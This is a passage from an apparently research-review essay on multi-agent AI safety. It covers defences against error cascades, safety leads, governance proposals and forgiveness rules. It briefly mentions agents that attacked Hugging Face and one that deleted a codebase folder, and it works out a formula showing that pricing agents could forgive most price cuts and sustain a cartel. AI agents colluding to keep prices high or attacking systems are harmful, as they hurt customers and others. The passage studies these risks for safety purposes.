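A defence against error cascades can fail by blocking too much. Xie and colleagues compared the claim-checking program with two other defences, one that judged each message as a whole and one that restricted the order in which agents could act. These two kept the planted error out of the final result in 79% and 76% of runs, but only 11% and 16% of runs produced a result that was both free of the error and usable. The claim-checking program achieved this in 88–93% of runs, but took 150–218 seconds per successful run, compared with 92 seconds when agents reviewed their own messages.

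Repairing the right agent can take less work than checking everything. Yu and colleagues disabled some agents' functions in teams built on a small Qwen model, which cut the teams' accuracy to 0.17. Restoring the original instructions of a single agent raised it to 0.31, almost the 0.32 of an intact team. They chose the agent whose work had deteriorated more than the errors it received could explain. In a separate test, giving retrieved evidence to one well-chosen agent raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and used 16% more tokens. The inputs in that test contained no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether the evidence reduced the spread of errors.

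Srinivasan and colleagues named a safety lead to counter diffusion of responsibility, but this was less dependable without a written safety specification. On the sepsis task, a lead alone gave uneven results with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Teams with both a lead and a specification were as safe as single agents, on average and in the worst tenth of runs.

A safety lead who can change any file is also a single point of failure. A mistaken lead might do as much damage as the misled managers in Xie and colleagues' tests.

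### Proposals for governance

All of these team remedies assume that one organisation controls every agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, makes this the basis of its analysis. A company can appoint a safety lead among its own agents. Companies that share a platform have to agree on rules before anyone can enforce a contract or a fine. The open internet may have no authority that both sides accept. The report identifies gaps in the evaluation of multi-agent systems and in standards for agent identity.

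A governance memo published in September 2026 covers some of the same topics. It grew out of a workshop of 40 experts that the Cooperative AI Foundation held with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, according to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). The foundation's announcement, *New Memo*, lists five areas for action: identifying agents, evaluating how they behave with other systems, monitoring and containing them, reporting incidents, and creating incentives through liability, insurance and procurement.

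Monitoring and containment have the most evidence behind them. Xie and colleagues' program and the fines in the simulated market both acted automatically while agents were working, as trading pauses do in real markets. Researchers already often test agents together, but it is doubtful how well these tests predict safety, since Srinivasan and colleagues found that a team's safety on one task was a poor guide to its safety on another.

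Agent identities have been tried only by accident, in the signed messages of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agents in the codebase already knew whose account had deleted the folder, but an identity would also have shown them whom to ask about it. The simulated fines loosely resemble legal liability, but they fell on the agents themselves, whereas liability would fall on the companies behind them. The fines don't test how those companies would then train or restrain their agents. None of the trials described here tests incident reporting.

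### The price of forgiveness

Hammond and colleagues list conflict and collusion as separate failures, but a remedy for one can encourage the other. The limit on the share of defections that an agent can safely forgive, which is one third with the usual payoffs, shows how. In the simulated market where Calvano and colleagues tested pricing programs, the corresponding profits are 37, 34, 22 and 12, and the same formula gives

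*g* ≤ min(1 − 3/22, 12/15) = 0.8.

Two sellers could therefore forgive four out of five price cuts and still keep each other at the monopoly price. With that much forgiveness, their cartel would be very unlikely to collapse by accident. If they never forgave, it would collapse at the first misread price. That would be good for customers, but the same unforgiving rule would ruin cooperation among agents sharing a codebase.

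No single rate of forgiveness suits both settings, so an agent has to consider whom its cooperation harms. Contracts solve part of the problem, because a victim can forgive every slip without inviting exploitation if the defector has to compensate it. But two sellers could use the same kind of contract to keep their prices up, and it would work just as well unless the enforcer refused to collect the compensation.
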